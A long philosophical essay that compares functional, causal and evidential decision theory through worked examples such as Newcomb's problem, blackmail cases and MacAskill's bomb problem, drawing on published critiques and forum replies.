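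The earlier claim that EDT's followers do better here because they are healthier is mistaken. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking and a fifth of people have the lesion. Half of those with the lesion and half of those without it follow EDT, and the rest follow CDT. Among followers of either theory, the chance of avoiding cancer is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 79.4%. With the earlier payoffs of $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for avoiding cancer, EDT's followers abstain and average $794,000, while CDT's followers smoke and average $795,000. A follower of FDT would do as well as CDT's followers.

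The claim is appealing because of a different comparison. Among people who just follow their tastes, abstainers average $990,000 and smokers average $11,000, because the smokers have the lesion. This compares people who make different choices, and it doesn't show what happens to people who adopt EDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem is unfair to EDT. If their evidentialist, Eve, lives among other evidentialists, none of them smoke, so there should be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Her belief in the correlation could be accurate only if she lived among people who decide differently, and did not know that she differed from them or what her own desires were. Under Greene's second step, we should correct such beliefs before scoring anyone. If Eve knew that smoking is not evidence of the lesion in people who reason as she does, EDT would permit her to smoke, and she would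 do as well as everyone else.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that if his child might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she adopted EDT. Her adopting it would at best be good news about her genes. Teaching it to her would only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

### When does the experiment start?

Teaching someone FDT can make her richer in Newcomb's problem, but only if she learns it before the prediction is made. Suppose Rachel can sign a contract that forces her to refuse the psychologist's bill on Monday. If the contract is available on Thursday, the day before he makes his prediction, CDT recommends signing, because that raises her average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. If somebody offers her the contract on Sunday, she should turn it down even if it is free,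 since signing can no longer affect her account and would cost her the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar pair of offers to show that Newcomb's problem differs from the lesion case. A follower of CDT would gladly sign a contract to take one box if it took effect before the prediction. She would refuse a contract not to smoke, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it wouldn't improve her chance of survival. So she treats the two cases differently when she can commit early, although CDT recommends taking the extra $1,000 in both once the choice arrives.

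Timing matters in the same way when we test theories. Let p be the probability, on Sunday, that the million is already in Rachel's account. Adopting a theory then has these results:

| When she adopts the theory | It recommends refusing the bill | It recommends taking the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, before the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Sunday, after the prediction | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

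If we start on Sunday, the theory that recommends taking the bill wins, just as it does when we vary acts. So comparing theories instead of acts favours one-boxing only if we also start before the prediction.

Greene's rule is to start the experiment when the agent can first adopt a decision theory, so that all the effects of adopting it count. If the psychologist made his prediction before Rachel was born, no theory she adopts could have influenced it. According to Greene, an experiment that credited her with a full account would then test whatever produced her, which he calls an "agent generator", rather than her rationality. Under FDT, however, she should refuse the bill whenever the prediction came from a model of her decision procedure, whether he made it last Friday or a century ago. So Greene's experiment supports FDT's advice only for predictions that a person's own theory could have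 influenced.

Someone who could rewrite her own decision theory, and cared only about the effects of doing so, would choose an even odder rule, which is to refuse the bill if the prediction came after the rewrite and take it if the prediction came before.

### Planning ahead without a contract

A contract takes foresight, and someone has to offer it. Greene examines three theories that try to get its benefits without one.

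The first comes from David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier described a "constrained maximiser", who considers which acts she would have benefited from planning earlier. As Greene restates the proposal, if following a plan maximises expected utility at some time t₀, and the plan involves doing A at a later time t₁, then the agent should do A at t₁. On this rule, an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box if t₀ falls before the prediction and both boxes if it falls after. Gauthier doesn't say which earlier time counts, so his theory doesn't settle what the agent should do.

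He later retreated to the narrower view that an agent should stick to a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. This works for assurances, such as a farmer's promise to help with his neighbour's harvest next week in return for help this week, because keeping the promise still leaves him better off than having made no deal. But carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves a person worse off than if she had never made it, so on the revised view she should not carry it out, and anyone who can predict her will ignore the threat.

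Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" resolves to follow a plan when she sees that it is the best available, and she later acts on that resolution even if another act has come to look better. Rachel would refuse the bill if she had heard about the psychologist on Thursday and resolved to refuse. But in the usual story she first hears about the prediction when he offers her the bill, so she has no resolution to act on, and under McClennen's theory she should take the money.

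Christopher Meacham replaces actual commitments with hypothetical ones. His "cohesive decision theory" tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act if she could have chosen at the very beginning, before she had any evidence. She picks a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, by maximising

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here CS is the strategy, w is a possible world, u(w) is how much she values that world, and ic is her initial credence function, the probabilities she would have assigned before learning anything. The colon stands for the link between strategy and world, which can be causal or evidential. If she isn't sure what her initial credences were, she averages over the possibilities.

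Greene argues that neither reading of the colon passes both of his tests. On the evidential reading, the strategy of not smoking is good news about the lesion, so the theory recommends abstaining. The causal reading gets the lesion right but runs into trouble with Newcomb's problem. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor makes his forecast at noon on July 1st, 2017. A one-boxing strategy is worth $999,000 more than a two-boxing one if that moment is still to come, and $1,000 less if it has passed. Let t be the agent's initial probability that it is still to come. One-boxing is better when

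t × $999,000 > (1 − t) × $1,000

and so when t is greater than 0.001. If the big prize were $10,000 instead of a million, t would have to exceed 0.1. But an agent without any evidence has no obvious way to estimate what the date is, so it is hard to say what the theory recommends. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this, since it doesn't ask when the prediction took place. As we have seen, though, that also takes FDT beyond what his own experiment supports.

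Meacham's motivation doesn't depend on predictors. In Satan's Apple, a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. If she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, which she would hate; otherwise she can stay. Eating one more slice can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so for each slice she does better by eating it. If she follows this reasoning for every slice, she eats them all and has to leave.

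Arntzenius and his colleagues reply that Eve's trouble is that she can't bind herself, and that disasters that happen only to agents like her don't count against a decision rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it. Greene thinks that blaming Eve's inability to bind herself is like blaming Newcomb's predictor. If we care only about the effects of individual acts, we should accept that good acts can add up to a disaster.

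### Parfit's drug

Derek Parfit was willing to accept something like that. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) retells an example from his book *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that he is in agony and so asks him to go on. Threats no longer influence him, so taking the drug was rational. But nobody thinks begging a robber to kill your children is rational, even when being in a state that makes you do it leaves you better off.

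Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, uses this distinction against Gauthier. Gauthier argued that we do better if we are really trustworthy, because we can't always hide our intentions. He concluded that it is rational to keep our promises even when we know that keeping them will be worse for us. Parfit replies that it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to acquire it, but irrational to act on it. He also points out that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times, which is close to Greene's complaint that Gauthier never says when to evaluate a plan.

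The man with the drug has lost the ability to decide anything, so a defender of FDT can say that the example isn't about a way of making decisions. Parfit has another case that is harder to dismiss. Someone with a bomb has enslaved another man by threatening to blow up the island they share. The slave turns himself into a person who visibly ignores threats. This is rational, since it will almost certainly free him. But suppose his master threatens him once more, by mistake, and will carry out the threat. The slave can still think clearly, and he knows that ignoring the threat will kill them both. On Gauthier's view, ignoring it is rational, which Parfit finds unbelievable.

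Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates the step that Parfit rejects. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You have an excellent reason to form the intention but, by the afternoon, no apparent reason to carry it out. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

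One solution to the toxin puzzle is that drinking is rational because the intention to drink was rational. *On the Rationalist Solution* argues that this fails. An intention to drink isn't a promise to yourself that you must keep, and Gauthier's appeal to self-interest doesn't rule out cases where it is rational to be disposed to act irrationally. If a profitable state of mind doesn't make the acts it produces rational, then in Newcomb's problem the one-boxers' million shows only that it pays to be a one-boxer, which causalists already accept.

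### The engineer's question

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz separates what an engineer should build from what a person should choose. An engineer who wants to build a successful agent will care which situations the agent's reputation gets it into, and may well give it a disposition to refuse blackmail. But for someone who has already received the blackmailer's letter, Schwarz writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The kind of person who refuses probably wouldn't have received the letter, but Schwarz doesn't see how that helps someone who already has it.

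He also notices that FDT doesn't quite answer the engineer's question. An engineer considers the effects of the one agent she is building. A follower of FDT considers what would be true if FDT *in general* recommended an act, including what other followers of the theory did long before she existed, which no engineer working today could bring about. So someone could think that rationality is about having profitable dispositions and still reject FDT.

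MacAskill makes a related complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge theories by "utility achieved", but he thinks they never settle what this measures. Sometimes they talk about how well agents who follow FDT do, and sometimes about the average result if someone faced the same dilemma repeatedly. Elsewhere they mention what theories achieve in practice, or what an agent would have received in other possible worlds. These measures can give different results, as they do in the transparent Newcomb problem.

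MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, and a *decision procedure*, which is what a person should have in mind when she acts. In chess, whoever delivers checkmate wins, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria of rightness for acts. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly look for the best decision procedure to follow over a lifetime. If so, the theories aren't direct rivals.

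If they are looking for a procedure, he doubts that FDT is the answer. The best procedure depends on what the world is like, and it also has to be usable. No human brain could calculate from moment to moment what CDT, EDT or FDT recommends, so people do better with rough rules they can apply.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill's post, offers a more exact measure, which is a policy's expected value according to the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before making any observations in the problem. In this sense, he says, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) gets the most utility. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus, even though avocado still looks better by your prior.

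Demski answers that we should score policies. Suppose your prior gave a 70% chance that you would prefer avocado, and a sandwich is worth 1 if you prefer it and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado scores 0.7, always choosing hummus scores 0.3, and choosing whichever you turn out to prefer scores 1. So even judged by the prior, the best policy is to act on what you learn. Scoring policies this way answers the objection about sandwiches and makes "utility achieved" precise, but it doesn't explain why someone who has made an observation should still care about the score she expected before she made it.

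Demski argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should score agents on the whole set-up. His test therefore starts before the predictor acts. Schwarz's test ignores how agents came to face the problem and starts when they have to choose, so it is unsurprising that the two tests have different winners.

### Could an argument settle the level?

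MacAskill's own proposal is to evaluate everything. On what he calls global CDT, the right act, character, rule or procedure is the one with the best expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though the right character is a cooperative one, perhaps because others can tell what the agent is like. MacAskill doesn't think "rational irrationality" describes this accurately, since no single thing is both rational and irrational when a rational disposition leads to the irrational act of cooperating.

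Anyone who wants the one-boxers' winnings to show that one-boxing is a rational *act* therefore needs a reason to judge acts by the theory or disposition behind them. Greene offers one. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality did too. If everyone had the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he suggests, those who did best should be the most rational.

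A causalist can accept all of this. She will say that finding an empty box is bad luck, and that two-boxers do best once we remove the difference by giving everyone the same box. Greene would answer that it isn't luck, because the box is empty as a result of the theory she follows. But that is true only if we are already testing theories and the test starts before the prediction. We can't use his principle to decide what to test, because we need to know what we are testing before we can say what counts as luck.

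Greene also argues that comparing theories would let us study ideal agents and people with limited time and brainpower in a single research programme. For people with these limits, we have to compare theories because some are harder to apply than others, whereas an act has the same results however someone arrives at it. A single programme is attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's point about brains. The best theory for people with human limits may be a collection of rules of thumb, and we don't usually say that every act such rules recommend is rational, since someone who follows a good rule can see that it has recommended the wrong act.

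The case for judging acts directly starts from the fact that a deliberating agent wants to know what to do now, and it seems that only her present options could be an answer. She can't choose to have been a different kind of person last Friday. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if the world is deterministic, a causalist can perform only one act, yet she decides by imagining that she performs others. Similarly, a follower of FDT can produce only one output, and decides by imagining that her procedure produces others. They conclude that any principled objection to controlling one's procedure would apply equally to controlling one's act. This answers the quick argument that nobody can choose an output, but it gives no positive reason to prefer outputs to acts.

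CDT's advice on Thursday can seem to provide one. Rachel should, according to CDT, make herself refuse the bill, so by CDT's own standard she is better off not following it. Parfit's examples suggest that this needn't be a problem for a causalist. If someone offered a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that seven was an even number, it would be rational to take a pill that produced the belief, but seven would still be odd. A one-boxer can object that a decision theory, unlike arithmetic, is supposed to help people get what they want. The causalist agrees, but says that on Monday the way to get what you want is to take the thousand dollars.

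## Do theories that profit from being predicted pay for it elsewhere?

They do, and how much they seem to pay depends on when we count the money. In the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, we could count before he makes his forecast or after the agent has looked into the second box:

| When we score | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction, on average | $990,010 | $11,000 |
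| On seeing a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| On seeing an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

FDT is far ahead in the first row and not ahead at all in any later row, because its lead comes from how rarely followers of CDT see a full box.

The theories tie on an empty box because this predictor considers only what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz has a demon who simply predicts whether she will take one box or two, and he says that CDT then does better on an empty box as well. To be sure of this demon's million, an agent must be ready to leave the thousand even when the other box is empty. If she would take it in that case, the demon could correctly predict two-boxing and leave the box empty, even if she would have taken only one box on seeing it full. A follower of FDT may therefore leave behind the only money in front of her.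 CDT now does $1,000 better whatever the agent sees, but its average payoff, assessed before she looks, is still $979,000 lower.

### A blackmailer who checks first

Giving up a thousand dollars to get a million is worthwhile, but in other cases the agent stands to lose far more after the prediction than she could have gained before it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a problem called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that notifies the agent and will publish the information. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

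Followers of CDT and EDT pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this and targets them. A follower of FDT refuses, because agents whose decision procedure leads them to refuse will seldom be blackmailed.

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The average losses are:

Pay: $1,000

Refuse: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, which makes the average loss from refusing $900. At 0.11% it would be $1,100, and FDT would recommend paying. (They print 0.011% for this second case, apparently by mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

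Suppose a million people face this blackmailer at the 0.09% rate. If they are all payers, they lose $1 billion in total. If they are all refusers, 900 of them still receive a demand and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. Refusing saves an average of $100 per person, but each of those 900 people could have paid $1,000 instead. Before the demands go out, a follower of CDT would spend up to $100 on a device that forced her to refuse. If she then received a demand, she would pay up to $999,000 to have the device removed.

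Schwarz describes a blackmailer who demands only $1, and he thinks it would be insane to refuse. But the smaller the demand, the more accurately she must predict before FDT recommends refusing. If exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay $1 only when she errs less than once in a million predictions. Schwarz assumes that she is extremely reliable and that the agent will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone later. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

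His critic artifax answered that if the blackmailer never errs, a refuser never receives a demand, so the loss Schwarz describes is impossible. Schwarz replied that he had always meant his predictors to be fallible, so the loss is possible. Artifax had already said that such losses would then be rare and that FDT would still do better on average. This is right when e is below the threshold, but the average is taken before the demand arrives, so it gives the 900 people no reason to think that refusing is best for them now.

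A LessWrong contributor called dxu defended refusing to pay by arguing that the person who faces the demand might be the real agent, or might only be a hypothetical version of her whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering. If she pays, she is almost certainly real. If she refuses, she is probably only hypothetical, and the real agent never hears from the blackmailer. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That seems a fair answer from anyone who has received a demand and knows that blackmailers sometimes make mistakes.

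### Paying for good news

EDT also profits from prediction, in the original Newcomb problem, and it has losses of its own. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter if exactly one of these things is true:

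- The house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay.

The letter explains all this, so a follower of EDT who receives it pays, because paying is then proof that the house has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites. The tickle defence can't help EDT here, because a follower of EDT pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

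Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. Payers get the letter only when the house is sound, so they lose 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900 on average. Refusers lose $100,000 on average. EDT pays, so its expected loss before the letters go out is $900 higher. But among people who get a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

So scoring late doesn't always favour CDT. A causalist will say that we should compare only letter-holders whose houses are in the same condition, and among them refusing always saves $1,000. But her argument then depends on grouping people the causal way as well as on scoring late.

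### The bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where following FDT is as bad for the agent as he can make it. She must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor had simulated the agent and would put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note saying that the prediction was Right, and had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. The agent is happy, is the last person in the universe, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

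CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT, as MacAskill reads it, recommends Left, because if her procedure's output were Left, the simulation would have taken Left too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Before the prediction, the two policies cost:

Take Left, even on seeing a bomb: D ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right: $100

Left is cheaper unless D is more than $10²⁶. If we value the agent's life at $10 million, her policy of taking Left costs far less than a trillionth of a cent on average. The policy is much less risky than driving across town to save $100. If ten billion people with this policy each faced the problem once a second, it would take about three million years, on average, for one of them to see a bomb.

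Once the agent has seen the bomb, she loses $100 by choosing Right and D by choosing Left. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle. He answers the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain by saying that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

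One commenter on the post noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. This turns out to matter a great deal:

| Policy | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases | Burns once in 10²⁴ cases |
| Take Left unless there is a bomb | Almost always pays $100 | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ cases |
| Always take Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |

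If the simulation saw no bomb, the middle policy is best, and FDT also recommends paying the $100 when there is a bomb. FDT's recommendation to burn therefore depends on the predictor having tested how the agent would respond to a bomb, which MacAskill can stipulate.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the agent to a gambler who takes an excellent bet, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver similarly says that we don't call people morons for boarding a plane that later crashes. These analogies don't settle what the agent should do now, because she can still take Right, while the gambler and the passengers had no choice left once the bet was lost or the plane was crashing.

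### Do guaranteed payoffs cost too much?

Several commenters attacked Guaranteed Payoffs itself, mainly using the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is stranded in the desert, and dying there would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the promise, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. Once she is safe in the city, she is certain that paying would only make her poorer, so Guaranteed Payoffs, CDT and EDT all forbid it. If she can foresee this, she can't sincerely promise to pay.

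An agent who would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem with a different story. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes in the Newcomb problem, and they conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on the story.

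Vaniver's example is a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor asks the agent for $1 if she loses, and pays her $2 if she wins, but only if he predicts that she would have paid had she lost. Someone who pays her losses makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 a toss on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs keeps her dollar once she sees that she has lost, so she gets nothing when she wins.

These examples show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off, but they refute MacAskill only if a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational. He can say that it is good to be someone who pays the driver even though paying is the wrong act.

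An agent could also pay the driver and still refuse to burn. The hitchhiker is alive because the driver correctly judged that she would pay, whereas the agent who sees the bomb has gained nothing from her willingness to take Left, because the predictor misjudged her. Someone could hold that we should accept a loss in return for benefits we have received, but not for ones we would have received if things had gone differently. This view isn't FDT, though, and it wouldn't get anyone Vaniver's 50 cents, since the person who has to pay is the one who lost the toss.

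### Perhaps she is the simulation

Another reply is that the agent should indeed do what is best for her now, but doesn't know whether she is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Suppose that she would take Left on seeing a bomb, and that the simulation saw one. Every run of the problem then contains a simulated agent who sees a bomb, but a real agent sees one only once in a trillion trillion runs. If she can't tell which she is, she should be almost certain that she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left hurts nobody and saves the real agent $100.

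The commenter who noticed the ambiguity about the simulation also saw a limit to this reply. Suppose the agent cares only about herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right, however likely it is that she is the simulation. The commenter thought that updateless decision theory, which is related to FDT, couldn't give this answer. It ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", and so makes an agent care about her copies. That might suit an artificial agent, but many people are plausibly selfish in this way.

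The reply also works only if the predictor used a simulation that the agent could mistake for herself. If the predictor reached the forecast by some other calculation, the agent would have no reason to wonder whether she was the simulation, but FDT would still recommend Left if the calculation modelled her decision procedure. The argument from simulation can therefore make FDT's advice look sensible in only some of the cases where FDT gives it.

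### Like father, like son

Yudkowsky and Soares know that refusing to pay someone who has already blackmailed you looks odd. They also consider the argument that if FDT's advice is odd enough, we might expect FDT to do badly in some fair problem that nobody has found yet. Schwarz's case Procreation may be such a problem.

A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a significant chance he would never have been born, and he would much rather live miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child. CDT recommends staying childless, since nothing he does now can undo his birth.

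Let a happy childless life be worth 10, a miserable life with a child 6, and never existing 0. Let s be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended staying childless. Under FDT, having the child is worth 6 and staying childless is worth (1 − s) × 10, so FDT recommends having the child when s is greater than 0.4. Under CDT, the options are worth 6 and 10 whatever s is, so CDT always recommends staying childless.

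This case differs from the bomb and blackmail cases because nobody has to make a mistake for the follower of FDT to lose. He loses every time he faces the choice, so FDT's defenders can't say such losses are rare. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

FDT does better on one measure, though a strange one, which is the total value of a family's lives when sons always follow the same theory as their fathers. A family that follows CDT ends after one happy life, worth 10. A family that follows FDT carries on with lives worth 6 each, and is ahead by the second generation. Artifax defended FDT in a similar way, saying that it makes the agent more likely to exist. But the comparison depends on sons inheriting the theory. If a son in the FDT family had switched to CDT last week, he would have had the same father and a better life. Anyone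 who wanted to advise him well, or to design him well, would choose CDT.

Artifax also objected that the story requires an endless line of fathers. If the father's choice was exactly the same as his son's, he too had a father who followed FDT, and so on. At some point there must have been a man whose belief about his father was false, or whose choice was only similar. A defender of FDT could exclude the case on this ground, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only where beliefs are accurate. It would be harder to exclude it on the ground that the outcome depends on what another follower of FDT does, because that is also true of the opening example in their own paper. That example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, in which two followers of FDT get $1,000,000 each and two causalists get $1,000 each.

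### Can we score a theory with a missing part?

These calculations all assume that we know what FDT recommends. MacAskill thinks that we often don't, and calls the theory a "promissory note" until somebody explains how to suppose that a fixed procedure gives a different output. He tries to imagine a world where 6288 + 1048, the sum in the calculator example, is not 7336. Either all of mathematics is different there, and so are the laws of nature, or every statement is true because a contradiction implies anything. He ends up imagining worlds without atoms, which doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

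Schwarz notes that mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime, but only to derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, because anything follows from a contradiction. He also asks whether we should hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when we suppose that it gives a different answer in one. If we don't, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

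It is also unclear when a predictor counts as running the agent's procedure. MacAskill describes two calculators that are alike except that the second shows a minus sign only when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing where the second calculator was made as it does here, the calculators compute different things, but if it means the opposite there, they compute the same thing. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about whether they are "really" computing the same thing. In Newcomb's problem, this would make FDT's score depend on how we interpret the predictor's machinery, because FDT's followers would take one box on one interpretation and both on another.

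One commenter replied that the calculators are plainly equivalent, just as a simulation would still be equivalent if it printed its answers in French, because we can translate between them and nothing else about them matters for predicting a choice. This is persuasive when an exact translation exists, but it doesn't settle cases where the predictor's model only resembles the agent, or where he has barely modelled her at all. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would apparently recommend two-boxing against him, which MacAskill thinks abandons the intuition that made FDT attractive. Several commenters thought two-boxing was right, since giving up the $1,000 wouldn't make an English agent Scottish.

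There is a long series of intermediate cases between this predictor and a perfect simulator, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change somewhere in the series should switch the right choice from two boxes to one. Vaniver answered that choices often switch suddenly. If one hotel slowly raises its price, a traveller will at some point start to prefer the other. But the hotels are almost equally good at that point, so the switch makes little difference to the traveller. By contrast, if a forecast either depends on the agent's procedure or doesn't, the value of one-boxing jumps by hundreds of thousands of dollars at a single step in the series.

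An agent could smooth out the jump by being unsure whether the forecast depends on her procedure. The calculation is the same as for someone who doubts that the predictor is genuine. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she should take one box when she thinks the chance of dependence is greater than one in 980. That makes FDT usable for someone who thinks there is a fact about dependence but doesn't know what it is. It helps less if MacAskill is right that there is no such fact.

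Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also notice when others are predicting them, and can reason about how the prediction depends on what they do. But a mathematician can reason this way because she doesn't know whether the conjecture is true. A follower of FDT may already be almost certain what her procedure will output, but she still has to suppose that it outputs something else.

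Their other answer is that CDT is no better off. They argue that when a causalist who took both boxes says she would have got nothing by taking one, she is imagining that a predictor she knows to be perfect made a mistake. This repeats their comparison with the calculator, since they think she changes her act while holding fixed the function that produces it. Schwarz denies that causalists do this. In his view, when they consider taking one box, they imagine that the agent's decision function outputs one-boxing and that the box contains whatever it actually contains. That is possible if the predictor can err, so the comparison with the calculator is strongest where the predictor is infallible.

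Demski tried to extend the argument to all of CDT's suppositions. He argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing that a physical event had gone differently also means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter objected that we can describe a physical system by its state and its laws, and ask what would follow if we suddenly changed the state. The change may break a law of nature, but the question has a definite answer. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

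Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind who takes one box. Such agents exist, and a good predictor would have recognised her as one of them. This kind of supposition seems to give FDT's answers in the transparent Newcomb problem and in the blackmail case. It would also avoid telling the man in Procreation to have children, since his father might have been a different kind of agent. But it gives up something Yudkowsky and Soares want, because supposing that one twin is the kind who cooperates doesn't by itself imply anything about the other.

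For now, we can score FDT only in problems whose descriptions specify what depends on the agent's procedure. The blackmailer and bomb problems do, so we could calculate their averages. Demski observes that the bomb case doesn't need impossible suppositions, because we can compare policies using the predictor's stated error rate. But if a predictor has studied an agent for years without ever simulating her, we can't say how many boxes a follower of FDT would take until someone specifies what depends on the agent's procedure.
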